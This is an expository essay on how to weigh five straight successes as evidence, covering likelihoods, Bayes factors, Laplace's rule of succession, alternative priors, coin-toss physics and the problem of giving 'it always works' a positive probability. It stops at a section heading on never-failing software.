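# Chance, a high success rate or a hidden cause: what five straight successes can show

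## Three explanations of the same five successes

Interpreting an unbroken run of successes is a problem of inductive inference, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is studied in both statistics and epistemology. Short runs are the difficult ones. A thousand straight successes are very unlikely to be due to luck, but five could be due to luck or to something else, and the chance that the sixth attempt succeeds depends on which explanation is right.

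A guessing game can illustrate all such cases. One person hides a coin under one of two cups, and a second person, who did not watch, guesses which cup it is under. She guesses correctly in all five rounds. The chance explanation is that she guessed blindly, with a known baseline success rate of one half, and was lucky. The high-rate explanation is that she reads something in the hider's face and picks the right cup most of the time, but not always. The deterministic explanation is that some condition guarantees success for as long as it holds. For example, a kettle behind the hider might reflect the cups, so that she cannot go wrong while it stays there. The kettle is also a hidden cause, meaning a condition that would produce the run but that an onlooker does not observe. If someone puts the kettle away after the fifth round, her success rate falls back to one half, and an onlooker could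 not have predicted this from the five results.

### How probable each explanation makes the run

Statisticians call one round of such a game a trial. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single trial succeeds. If p stays the same from trial to trial and no result influences another, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is the binomial probability

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

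where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes and n − k failures can fall. A blind guesser gets exactly four out of five right with probability 5 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.16, because the one miss can come in any of five places. A perfect score can come about in only one way, so for five out of five the formula shrinks to p⁵.

The probability that a hypothesis gave to the data observed is the likelihood of that hypothesis. For five successes the likelihoods are these:

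| Success rate p | Likelihood of five successes | Multiple of the likelihood at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 18.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 |

The likelihood in the top row, about 3%, means that a blind guesser who plays many sets of five rounds will get a perfect score in about one set out of 32. A likelihood is easy to mistake for the probability that the hypothesis is true, which here would be the probability that this particular guesser guessed blindly.

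Five straight successes are almost 19 times as likely at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5, but only 1.7 times as likely at p = 1 as at p = 0.9, and 1.05 times as likely at p = 1 as at p = 0.99. They therefore count heavily against blind guessing, but barely help distinguish a guesser who is right 99 times in 100 from one who cannot be wrong.

The high-rate explanation seldom comes with an exact p attached. The usual remedy is to average the likelihood over all the rates that p might have, weighting each by how credible it was beforehand. The simplest weighting is the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every p from 0 to 1, and the average is then

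∫₀¹ p⁵ dp = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

For a particular sequence with a successes and b failures, the same integral equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, which for five successes and no failures is 120/720, or 1/6. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used this integral in a 1932 genetics problem, which Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) work through in detail in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. The answer can also be found without calculus, because under a uniform prior the six possible totals, from zero to five successes, are equally probable.

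The probability is only one sixth because half of a uniform prior lies on rates below one half, where five straight successes rarely happen. If the prior covers only rates from one half upwards, the average rises to about 0.33, so the choice of what counts as "a high rate" changes the result by a factor of about two. The uniform prior can still represent a high rate after five successes, since about 98% of the belief within it then lies on rates above one half. It is also the prior behind Laplace's rule of succession, so the example below uses it.

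### Two onlookers with different priors

A likelihood becomes a probability for the hypothesis itself only in combination with a prior, the probability that the hypothesis had before the data. The result is the posterior, its probability once someone has taken the data into account. Bayes's rule connects the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put it in words:

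posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods. When both hypotheses specify an exact rate, it is one number in the table divided by another. Etz and Wagenmakers trace the use of this simple ratio as a measure of evidence back to Johann Lambert in 1760. When one hypothesis leaves the rate open, its averaged likelihood replaces the exact one.

Five successes give "always" (p = 1) a Bayes factor of 32 over a fair chance and 6 over an unknown rate. They give the unknown rate a factor of about 5.3 over a fair chance. Kass and Raftery proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors, which a statistics textbook by Navarro and Foxcroft adopts as the more cautious of two common scales. A factor between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence, and one between 20 and 150 is "strong". The guesser's run is therefore strong evidence for "always" over luck, but only positive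 evidence for it over an unknown rate. The labels describe only the strength of the evidence from the data, so two people can accept them and still reach very different conclusions.

Suppose that two onlookers watch the game. The first has seen many games like it and knows that people mostly guess. She puts 0.90 on a fair chance, 0.09 on an unknown rate and 0.01 on "always". (The last figure is a point mass, a positive probability on the single value p = 1, which a uniform prior alone would not supply.) To update, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood:

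- fair chance: 0.90 × 1/32 = 0.0281
- unknown rate: 0.09 × 1/6 = 0.0150
- "always": 0.01 × 1 = 0.0100

The products add up to 0.0531, and dividing each one by that total gives her posterior probabilities. The second onlooker has no idea what to expect, so gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one third and does the same calculation.

| Explanation | First onlooker: prior | First onlooker: posterior | Second onlooker: prior | Second onlooker: posterior |
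|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair chance | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Unknown rate | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| "Always" | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Both onlookers have reasoned correctly from the same five results. The first now thinks "always" nineteen times as probable as she did before, but luck is still her best explanation. The second is fairly confident that the guesser cannot miss. Because the Bayes factor is 32, anyone who began by thinking "always" less than one thirty-second as probable as luck will still think luck more probable.

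Diaconis (2003) points out in *The Problem of Thinking Too Much* that the prior can matter when trials are few, and that fifty trials are often enough to make its influence negligible. In the guessing game, the first onlooker would need fewer to abandon luck as an explanation. After ten straight successes, her probability for a fair chance would be about 0.05. She would still be unsure between "always" and an unknown rate, which the data separate much more slowly.

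The second onlooker's prior of equal thirds is not neutral, because it assigns a one-in-three probability, before any rounds, to the guesser having an infallible method. Few people would assign that probability to a stranger with two cups, but they might well do so for a light switch, and then a posterior of 0.83 or more after five presses is quite reasonable.

### What "deterministic" means here

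The kettle makes success certain in this game, in this room, while it stands on that shelf. This is a claim about the set-up, and it implies nothing about whether the universe is deterministic. Tossing a coin, the textbook example of chance, shows how different the two claims are.

Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* sets out the mathematician Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of a coin toss, which calculates the result without referring to chance. A coin leaves the hand with an upward velocity U and turns at a rate A. Gravity, g, brings it back to its starting height after 2U/g seconds, by which time it has turned through an angle of 2AU/g. If it starts tails up and does not bounce, it lands heads when that angle is between 90 and 270 degrees, tails between 270 and 450, heads again between 450 and 630, and so on.

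The randomness in a coin toss comes from the thrower. Diaconis timed ordinary tosses with a stopwatch and counted the turns by tying a strand of dental floss to the coin and unwinding it afterwards. A typical one-foot toss starts at about five and a half miles an hour, lasts half a second and spins at 35 to 40 revolutions per second, which makes 17 to 20 full turns. One extra revolution per second, a change of about 3%, adds half a turn and reverses the result, and most people cannot control their thumbs that precisely. The bands of speed and spin that lead to heads and to tails alternate so closely that almost any reasonable spread of starting conditions gives each result about half the time.

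A machine can be that precise. Diaconis reports that colleagues in the Harvard physics department built him a coin flipper that "comes up heads every time". Gallow adds that the coin lands heads if it is loaded heads up and tails if it is loaded tails up. So p = 1 for heads when the coin is loaded heads up. Someone who saw only that five tosses landed heads would have the same evidence as someone who watched a lucky streak of hand tosses. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, recall that Rosencrantz wins 92 bets in a row on heads at the start of Tom Stoppard's *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*. They point out that a person could do this by hand after learning a toss in which the coin seems to flip but only wobbles.

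Ordinary coin tosses wobble slightly. In 2007, Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that this wobble keeps the starting face up for slightly more of the flight, so a coin should land on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025), using 350,757 filmed flips by 48 people with 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times (50.8%). They landed heads 175,421 times (50.0%), because the throwers varied the starting side.

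Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% in the preprint of the study (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), and the bias faded as people practised. The flippers knew the hypothesis. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone steered the results but could not rule it out.

Five same-side landings in a row would barely favor a same-side rate of 50.8% over one of 50%, with a Bayes factor of about 1.08. The mathematician Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that telling 51% from 50% takes about 250,000 trials. That is a demanding standard, because the typical sampling error with that many trials is only a tenth of the gap between the two rates.

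The success rate of a coin toss depends on how much of the toss the description includes. Heads has a rate of 0.500 if we know only that a person will flip a coin, and 0.508, the study's average, if we also know that the coin starts heads up. The result is certain if we know the exact velocity and spin, or, with the Harvard machine, just how the coin was loaded. List and Pivato (2015) make this idea precise in *Emergent Chance*. They call a system's history deterministic if, at every moment, its past allows only one continuation, and they show that whether a history is deterministic can depend on the level of description. A toss may have one possible future when described by its exact physical state and two when described in everyday terms.

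Philosophers disagree about whether the everyday probability of one half is a real chance if the world is deterministic. Karl Popper, David Lewis and more recently Jonathan Schaffer have held that it would only measure ignorance. List and Pivato defend it as an objective feature of the higher level, and Gallow thinks it reflects partly ignorance and partly how the world is. We can weigh five successes without settling this dispute because, as Gallow notes, someone who refuses to call the number a chance can accept all the same claims about it as claims about epistemic probability.

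A longer run of successes also could not settle whether the world is deterministic. Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, proves that deterministic and indeterministic descriptions of the kinds found in science can yield the same probabilities for everything an observer records, so those probabilities cannot show which kind is right. The deterministic explanation of the guessing game is only that something present in those five rounds ruled out a miss, which the players can test by moving the kettle.

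## Estimating an unknown success rate from an unbroken run

Suppose the high-rate explanation is correct, so the guesser has a single fixed but unknown success rate below 1. An onlooker who wants to bet on the sixth round has only the five correct guesses as evidence.

The observed frequency of success is 5/5, or 1. This is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the data most probable. It is a poor estimate of the true rate. A guesser whose true rate is 0.87 gets a perfect score in about half of her sets of five rounds, and each of those sets gives an estimate of 1. The estimate is also the same after one success as after a thousand. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, object that a rate of 1 makes predictions certain, which no finite experience can justify.

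The usual margin of error does not help after an unbroken run. Megill and Pavičić (2011), in *Estimating Bernoulli trial probability from a small sample*, imagine drawing five marbles from an urn, putting each one back, and finding all five white. The textbook standard error for a proportion f in n draws is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is zero when f is 0 or 1. So this method estimates that the urn holds no red marbles, with no uncertainty, although five draws could easily miss a few reds.

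### Deriving the rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this mistake by averaging over all the rates that could have produced the run. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the method behind it in 1774. The logician John Venn, who ridiculed the rule, later gave it its name. For five successes the derivation has four steps:

1. Start with the uniform prior, which has a density of 1 at every p from 0 to 1.
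2. Multiply it by the likelihood of the run, which gives p⁵.
3. Divide by the area under that curve, 1/6, so that the total probability is 1. The posterior density is then 6p⁵.
4. Average p over the posterior to get the probability that the next trial succeeds:

∫₀¹ p × 6p⁵ dp = 6/7 ≈ 0.857

The same steps give (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials, and (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) after s successes and f failures.

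Megill and Pavičić build up to the formula from a finite set of coins, which makes the averaging easier to picture. If there are only two possible coins, with heads rates of 1/4 and 3/4, and each is equally likely to be the one in use, then after five heads the probability that it is the 3/4 coin is 243/244. The probability of a sixth head is 0.748. With ten possible coins, at rates of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the probability of a sixth head is 0.853. This probability approaches 6/7 as the number of coins grows.

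The same answer follows without calculus because every possible total number of successes is equally likely. Five successes in five trials has probability 1/6 and six in six has probability 1/7, so the chance that a run of five becomes a run of six is 1/7 divided by 1/6, or 6/7.

The estimate of 0.857 is very uncertain. For the five white marbles, Megill and Pavičić calculate an 80% interval of 0.017 to 0.319 for the proportion of reds, which corresponds to 0.68 to 0.98 for the guesser's success rate.

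The rule also holds when the number of possible trials is finite. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces this version to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. They considered an urn with a limited number of balls, drawn without replacement, and treated every possible mixture of colors as equally probable. After m white balls in a row, the next is white with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn holds. This version replaces the unknown rate p with the proportion of white balls in the urn, which answers critics such as the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distrusted talk of "unknown probabilities".

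A similar formula applies to predictions of more than one success. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, give the probability that s straight successes will be followed by k more as (s + 1)/(s + k + 1). After five successes, the next five all succeed with probability 6/11, or 0.55, and the next hundred with probability 6/106, or about 0.06. Wagenmakers and Matzke criticize the fall towards zero as k grows, because it rules out any law without exceptions. But the fall is appropriate for the high-rate explanation, since any fixed rate below 1 eventually produces a failure.

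### The sunrise problem

Laplace's best-known use of the rule is in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* of 1814. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and supposed that the sun had risen on every one. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Zabell calculates that, by the same reasoning, the probability that it will rise every day for the next 4,000 years is only 0.56.

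Laplace was perhaps ridiculed more for this calculation than for anything else he wrote, but critics often leave out his next sentence, which says that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. The calculation shows only how much confidence repetition alone would justify.

The sunrise example was already old. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume wrote that it would sound ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, replied in an appendix by imagining a person who has just come into the world and watches the sun return day after day. Price calculated the probability that the sun's chance of returning is above one half, a different quantity from the one Laplace calculated. Like Laplace, he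 warned that such results "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature".

Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who did most to popularize Laplace's methods, described the rule's probabilities as minimum values that other knowledge could raise. Other knowledge does raise the probability for the sunrise, and for an onlooker who can see the kettle behind the hider, but it can also lower the probability. For example, the onlooker who began with a probability of 0.90 for blind guessing gives a sixth success a probability of about 0.69 when she averages over her three explanations.

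### Beta priors

The uniform prior is one member of a family, the Beta distributions, that can express many other opinions about p. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Multiplying this by the likelihood of s successes and f failures changes only the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f). The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b). After five straight successes the estimate is therefore

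(5 + a)/(5 + a + b)

In effect, a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which adds one of each. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Prior | Probability that the sixth trial succeeds | Probability that the next five all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.857 | 0.55 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.917 | 0.72 |
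| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 1 (as a limit) | 1 (as a limit) |
| Informative, Beta(10, 10) | 0.600 | 0.10 |

The Beta(10, 10) prior would suit someone who has watched similar players and found that most have success rates close to one half. It has the same weight as twenty earlier rounds of which the guesser got ten right. With this prior, five successes raise the estimated success rate only from 0.5 to 0.6.

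The other three priors all have some claim to represent ignorance. Haldane's prior does so by adding no imaginary results at all. It also spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), a scale that has no end in either direction. As a result, the area under its density is infinite, and no rescaling can turn it into a proper probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper. They still use improper priors when the data lead to a proper posterior, but an unbroken run does not. After five successes the density is proportional to p⁴/(1 − p), which still has an infinite area near p = 1. The 1 in the table is only the value that the estimate approaches as a and b shrink towards zero. Haldane's prior needs at least one success and one failure before it gives a usable answer, and for an unbroken run it leads straight back to the observed frequency. (It is a different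 prior from the mixture that Haldane used in 1932, which gave exact values of p a probability of their own.)

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that would not depend on the scale used to describe the unknown rate. Suppose that one onlooker thinks about p, the guesser's chance of getting a round right, while another thinks about q, her chance of getting two in a row right, which is p². Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about q, but a uniform prior on p gives a probability of 1/2 that p is below one half, while a uniform prior on q gives 1/4. If each onlooker uses a uniform prior on their own quantity, then after five successes the first estimates p as 6/7 and the second as 7/8.

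Jeffreys's recipe gives both onlookers the same answer. It makes the density at each rate proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a trial distinguishes that rate from its neighbors. Raising the success rate from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the failure rate, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 cuts the failure rate by only 2%. The density is therefore higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle, which makes the estimate after five successes higher than Laplace's.

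The two priors give different answers because each represents ignorance by meeting a different requirement. The uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ranges of p, while Jeffreys's prior gives the same answer whatever scale is used to express p. An observer who knows nothing about p has no evidence for preferring either requirement. Martin and colleagues see the difference as a reason to doubt both priors, since two representations of the same ignorance should give the same answer from the same data.

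One proposed method needs no prior. It rates how possible each value of the success rate p is by calculating how often that value would produce a result that fits it as badly as the observed one. The estimate is the number with the smallest upper bound on its expected squared error. After unbroken runs, these estimates generally fall between those of Laplace and Jeffreys.

A longer run would not fully remove the effect of the prior. After 100 straight successes, the estimates for the next trial are close, at 0.990 with the uniform prior and 0.995 with Jeffreys's. But the chance of a failure is 1 in 102 with the uniform prior and 1 in 202 with Jeffreys's, compared with 1 in 7 and 1 in 12 after five successes. As the run continues without a failure, the ratio between the two chances moves toward two rather than one, which matters if a failure would be serious.

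### Counting in days or hours

A guessing game comes in rounds, so it is clear what counts as a trial. This is less clear when something simply goes on working. Suppose that a boiler has run for five days without a fault. If each day is a trial, the rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or 0.857, that the next day will also be free of faults. If each hour is a trial, the boiler has had 120 successes, and a good day requires 24 more in a row. The formula for longer predictions gives

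(120 + 1)/(120 + 24 + 1) = 121/145 ≈ 0.834

Both calculations use the same boiler record but different priors. A uniform prior on the daily rate gives a fault-free first day a probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the hourly rate gives it a probability of 1/25, because it treats every total from 0 to 24 good hours as equally likely. After five fault-free days, the two forecasts are much closer.

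With less evidence, the gap between estimates can be large. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates the probability of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 0.52.

Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to drop the division into trials and to treat earthquakes, or in our example faults, as events that occur at an unknown rate λ per unit of time. They look for a prior on λ that stays the same whether the unit is an hour or a year, and find that its density must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior is improper, and if no event has happened yet, it gives the absurd result that none ever will. They therefore add one imaginary event. The probability of no event during a further time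 t, after an event-free time T, is then

1/(1 + t/T)

For one more good day after five, the formula gives a probability of 5/6, or 0.833. Laplace's rule approaches the same value as the trials become shorter, and gives 0.833 when each trial is one minute. The formula's result doesn't depend on the unit of time, but only because it assumes a fault that nobody has seen. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it will overestimate the probability of events when there is good reason to expect them to be rare.

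### The argument from ignorance

Some early users of the rule treated the uniform prior as the only reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about p. Bayes himself seems to have been less sure. Price reported that Bayes came to think that not everyone would accept the assumption behind his solution. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Before the trials, the observer knows nothing about p except that it lies between 0 and 1.
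2. An observer who has no reason to favor any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities.
3. The possibilities to treat equally are the values of p, so equal ranges of p should have equal probabilities.
4. The trials are like draws from an urn with a fixed proportion p of winning balls.

Together these premises give the uniform prior and a probability of 6/7 for the sixth trial.

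Keynes attacked the claim to complete ignorance. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had assigned a probability of one half to the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" because, he held, we know nothing about it. Keynes replied that we know a good deal about the words "coefficient" and "positive". He asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for people who know no Arabic. Zabell considers this kind of objection fatal, because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. In the guessing game, the onlooker knows that there are two cups and that people cannot normally see through them.

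Other critics, including the logician George Boole in 1854 and the German philosopher Johannes von Kries in 1886, gave cases in which treating possibilities as equally probable led to paradox. Von Kries settled for a more modest principle, which allows equal probabilities only when the observer's knowledge bears equally on each alternative. Zabell finds that the best statements of this principle come close to tautology, and he concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so. On this view, equal probabilities are a starting assumption and cannot be derived from ignorance.

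The premise about which possibilities to treat equally is even more troublesome. The example of p and p² showed that different scales give different answers, and other choices make a bigger difference. Six rounds of the guessing game can produce 64 different sequences of right and wrong guesses. An onlooker could apply the principle of equal probabilities as faithfully as Laplace did by giving each sequence a probability of 1/64. Two of the sequences begin with five successes, one ending in a success and the other in a failure, so the probability of a sixth success stays at one half. This onlooker could watch any number of rounds without learning anything about the next one.

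Critics also disputed the comparison with an urn. Boole pointed out that the rule is valid only if observing an event is like drawing a ball. Venn gave examples in which past successes make further successes less likely, and De Morgan's remarks about minima do not cover these. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that the chance of drawing one black ball from ten million is the same for everybody, whereas the probability of a sunrise varies from person to person.

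The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson found a way to do without the urn in 1924. He assumed that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability, a property now known as exchangeability. In the guessing game, for example, four hits followed by a miss are as probable as a miss followed by four hits. To recover Laplace's rule, he also had to assume that every total number of successes is equally probable. He later derived a more general formula containing a positive number k that his assumptions did not fix. With two possible outcomes, it gives (5 + k)/(5 + 2k) after five successes, which is Laplace's estimate when k is 1 and Jeffreys's when k is 1/2.

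In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that exchangeability alone is enough to derive a general rule of succession. His rule covers Venn's examples too. If someone deals cards from a shuffled pack and the first five are red, the chance that the sixth is red falls from 1/2 to 21/47, although every order of the cards was equally probable. De Finetti also accepted the variation that Bertrand complained of. Two people who both regard the trials as exchangeable can reasonably give different probabilities for the sixth success. After a long enough series, both will expect future successes at about the observed frequency, for almost any priors. Five trials are too few for this, so 6/7 is one reasonable opinion among several.

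The statistician R. A. Fisher observed that the rule of succession follows mathematically from its assumptions, so a critic can only show that a particular case does not satisfy them. Johnson's version makes this fairly easy to check. An observer who regards the trials as exchangeable can ask whether, before they began, she thought every total from zero to five successes equally probable. She might say yes for a new kind of device that she does not understand, but she would probably expect two or three successes from a stranger guessing between two cups. Blind guessing gives one of those two totals 62.5% of the time, while the uniform prior gives them a combined probability of only one third.

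## Giving "it always works" a probability of its own

Laplace's uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior and the Beta(10, 10) prior give different probabilities for a sixth success, but all three assign zero probability to a success rate of exactly 1. That probability would still be zero after a million straight successes. An onlooker who uses one of these priors has ruled out the deterministic explanation before the first trial, perhaps without noticing.

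### Why a smooth prior rules out "always"

A smooth prior assigns probability to ranges of p, and narrower ranges get less. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p lies between 0.999 and 1 is 0.001, and the probability that it lies between 0.999999 and 1 is 0.000001. The single value p = 1 has no width, so its probability is zero. Five successes raise the probability of the range from 0.999 to 1 to about 0.006, and a thousand would raise it to 0.63. No number of successes can raise the probability of p = 1, because Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by some number, and zero times any number is zero.

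Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, points out that this happens with every Beta(a, b) prior in which a and b are both above zero. Each of these priors adds some imaginary failures to the record, and any failure in the record rules out the possibility that failures never happen.

This might look like a quirk of spreading probability over infinitely many rates. But the English philosopher C. D. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, found much the same problem in a finite series. Suppose that there will be N trials in all and that every total number of successes, from 0 to N, is equally probable beforehand. The probability that all N succeed, once the first n have succeeded, then follows in three steps:

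1. Before any trials, "all N succeed" is one of N + 1 equally probable totals, so its probability is 1/(N + 1).
2. If it is true, the first n trials are certain to succeed. Averaged over all the totals, the probability that the first n succeed is 1/(n + 1).
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (n + 1)/(N + 1).

If the guessing game lasts 1,000 rounds, the probability of a perfect score after five correct guesses is 6/1,001, or 0.6%. The guesser would have to get the first 500 rounds right before a perfect score became more likely than not, and the first 950 before its probability reached 95%.

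Etz and Wagenmakers list three derivations of this formula earlier than Broad's, the oldest by Prevost and L'Huilier in 1799. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) quote an example that De Morgan discussed in 1847. If 100 cases have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing too. De Morgan thought the calculation correct but "at variance with all our notions".

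Broad himself concluded that probability theory alone cannot justify our confidence in well-established generalizations. It needs a premise about the physical world, and he thought it very hard to find one that was both plausible and more than a tautology. Without one, Broad (1920) wrote in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, induction would be "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck". Jeffreys called the result "preposterous" because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

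Whether the result is preposterous depends on the case. For a guesser who reads faces, a 0.6% chance of a perfect score over 1,000 rounds seems, if anything, too high. For a claim that may well hold without exception, it seems much too low. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved when they wrote. Computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception. A uniform prior would still give the conjecture a probability of zero, and only a 50% chance that it holds for all of the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers.

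### A positive probability for the law

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch answered Broad in a series of articles between 1919 and 1923. They gave the general law a positive prior probability of its own and kept that probability the same however many cases the law covers. In the 1921 article they also wrote Bayes's rule in odds form, which was new at the time.

Haldane turned the idea into a formula in 1932. He gave the law a point mass, k, and spread the remaining probability, 1 − k, over all the other rates. (He was counting exceptions, so his law set their rate at 0, which is the same as a success rate of 1.) When the spread is uniform, n straight successes have the following effect:

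1. If the law is true, every trial succeeds, so the likelihood of the run is 1.
2. If the law is false, the likelihood is the average of pⁿ over the uniform prior, which is 1/(n + 1).
3. The Bayes factor for the law is the first likelihood divided by the second, or n + 1.
4. Multiplying the prior odds, k/(1 − k), by n + 1 and converting the result to a probability gives the posterior probability of the law:

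(n + 1)k/(nk + 1)

The factor n + 1 is also the number of possible totals, from 0 to n successes. The uniform alternative gives each total the same probability, while the law puts all its probability on n successes.

If the law starts with a probability of one half, five successes raise it to 6/7, or 0.857. Laplace's rule gives the same number for something much weaker, a success on the sixth trial alone. Here, 6/7 is the probability that no trial will ever fail. To predict the sixth trial, an onlooker has to combine two possibilities. If the law is true, a success is certain, and if it is false, Laplace's rule applies:

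6/7 + (1/7 × 6/7) = 48/49 ≈ 0.980

Wagenmakers and colleagues call this Haldane's rule of succession. Its general form is 1 − 1/(n + 2)², so the chance of a failure on the next trial falls with the square of the run's length. After five successes, that chance is 1 in 49, compared with 1 in 7 under Laplace's rule. After a hundred, it is 1 in 10,404, compared with 1 in 102. Haldane's own version contains a slip, probably a printing error, that doubles the chance of a failure when k is one half.

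Predictions about longer runs depend much more on k. The table shows what five successes imply for four values.

| Prior probability of the law | Probability of the law after five successes | Sixth trial succeeds | Next hundred all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform prior alone) | 0 | 0.857 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.865 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.914 | 0.434 |
| 0.50 | 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.865 |

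The probabilities for the sixth trial are fairly close, but those for the next hundred trials differ by a factor of 15. A hundred more successes are unlikely at most rates below 1, so the probability of a long run comes mainly from the law and cannot fall below the probability of the law itself. Someone who began with k at one half can therefore give even a million further successes a probability of about 0.857.

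With k at 0.01, five successes raise the law's probability nearly sixfold, but only to 5.7%. It would take 98 straight successes to bring it to one half. The table also leaves out blind luck. The onlooker who began with a probability of 0.90 for blind guessing gives a probability of about 0.20 that the next hundred rounds will all succeed, and 0.19 of that comes from "always".

A single failure reduces the probability of the law to zero, whatever k was. Etz and Wagenmakers quote two beliefs that Haldane thought well supported but not certain: Goldbach's conjecture, and the claim that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. The Cambridge Philosophical Society heard Haldane's paper in December 1931, and the next month Harold Urey and his colleagues published their discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01.

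Before the first trial, "it never works" may be as credible as "it always works". *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys set aside equal shares of the prior for these two extremes. In 1933 he gave one third to each and one third to everything between them. The first success eliminates "never", and "always" again reaches 6/7 after five. If the rates in between are given one half and the extremes share the other half equally, "always" starts at one quarter and reaches only three quarters after five successes, and the probability of a sixth success is 0.964.

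If p is the proportion of successes in an endless series, it can equal 1 even though some trials fail. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of a series in which only the prime-numbered trials fail. There are infinitely many failures, but they become so rare that their proportion shrinks to zero. Broad's finite version avoids this problem because "all N trials succeed" allows no exceptions. It also suits the guessing game better, since the kettle guarantees success only for the rounds played while it is on the shelf.

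### "Always" and "nearly always"

Five successes are enough to favor the law by a factor of 6 because the uniform alternative includes many low success rates. The factor is much smaller against an alternative that also predicts a long run of successes. The next table shows the Bayes factor for "always" after five successes and the number of straight successes needed for a factor of 20, where Kass and Raftery begin to call evidence strong.

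| Alternative to "always" | Bayes factor after five successes | Successes needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 32 | 5 |
| Uniform prior on p | 6 | 19 |
| p = 0.9 | 1.7 | 29 |
| p = 0.99 | 1.05 | 299 |
| p = 0.999 | 1.005 | 2,995 |
| Beta(99, 1), with an average p of 0.99 | 1.05 | 1,881 |

For fixed success rates close to 1, the number of straight successes needed is about three divided by the failure rate, or about 300 for a guesser who misses once in a hundred rounds.

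The last row shows that an unknown high rate is harder to rule out than a known one. Wagenmakers and colleagues derive the Bayes factor for "always" against a Beta(α, 1) prior, which is n/α + 1 after n straight successes. Larger values of α put more of the prior belief near p = 1. With α at 99, the average rate is 0.99, but reaching 20 to 1 in favour of "always" takes about six times as many successes as it does against a fixed rate of 0.99. This is because each success shifts belief within the alternative towards rates closer to 1, which brings its predictions closer to those of "always".

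The difference between the two explanations is also small if only the next trial matters. The law makes a sixth success certain, and a rate of 0.99 makes it nearly certain. But at a rate of 0.99, the probability of an unbroken run is only 0.37 over a hundred further trials and 0.05 over 300. It therefore takes roughly as many trials to tell the explanations apart as it does for the difference to matter. Someone who has to rely on something thousands of times will need other evidence that it cannot fail.

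### Software that has never failed

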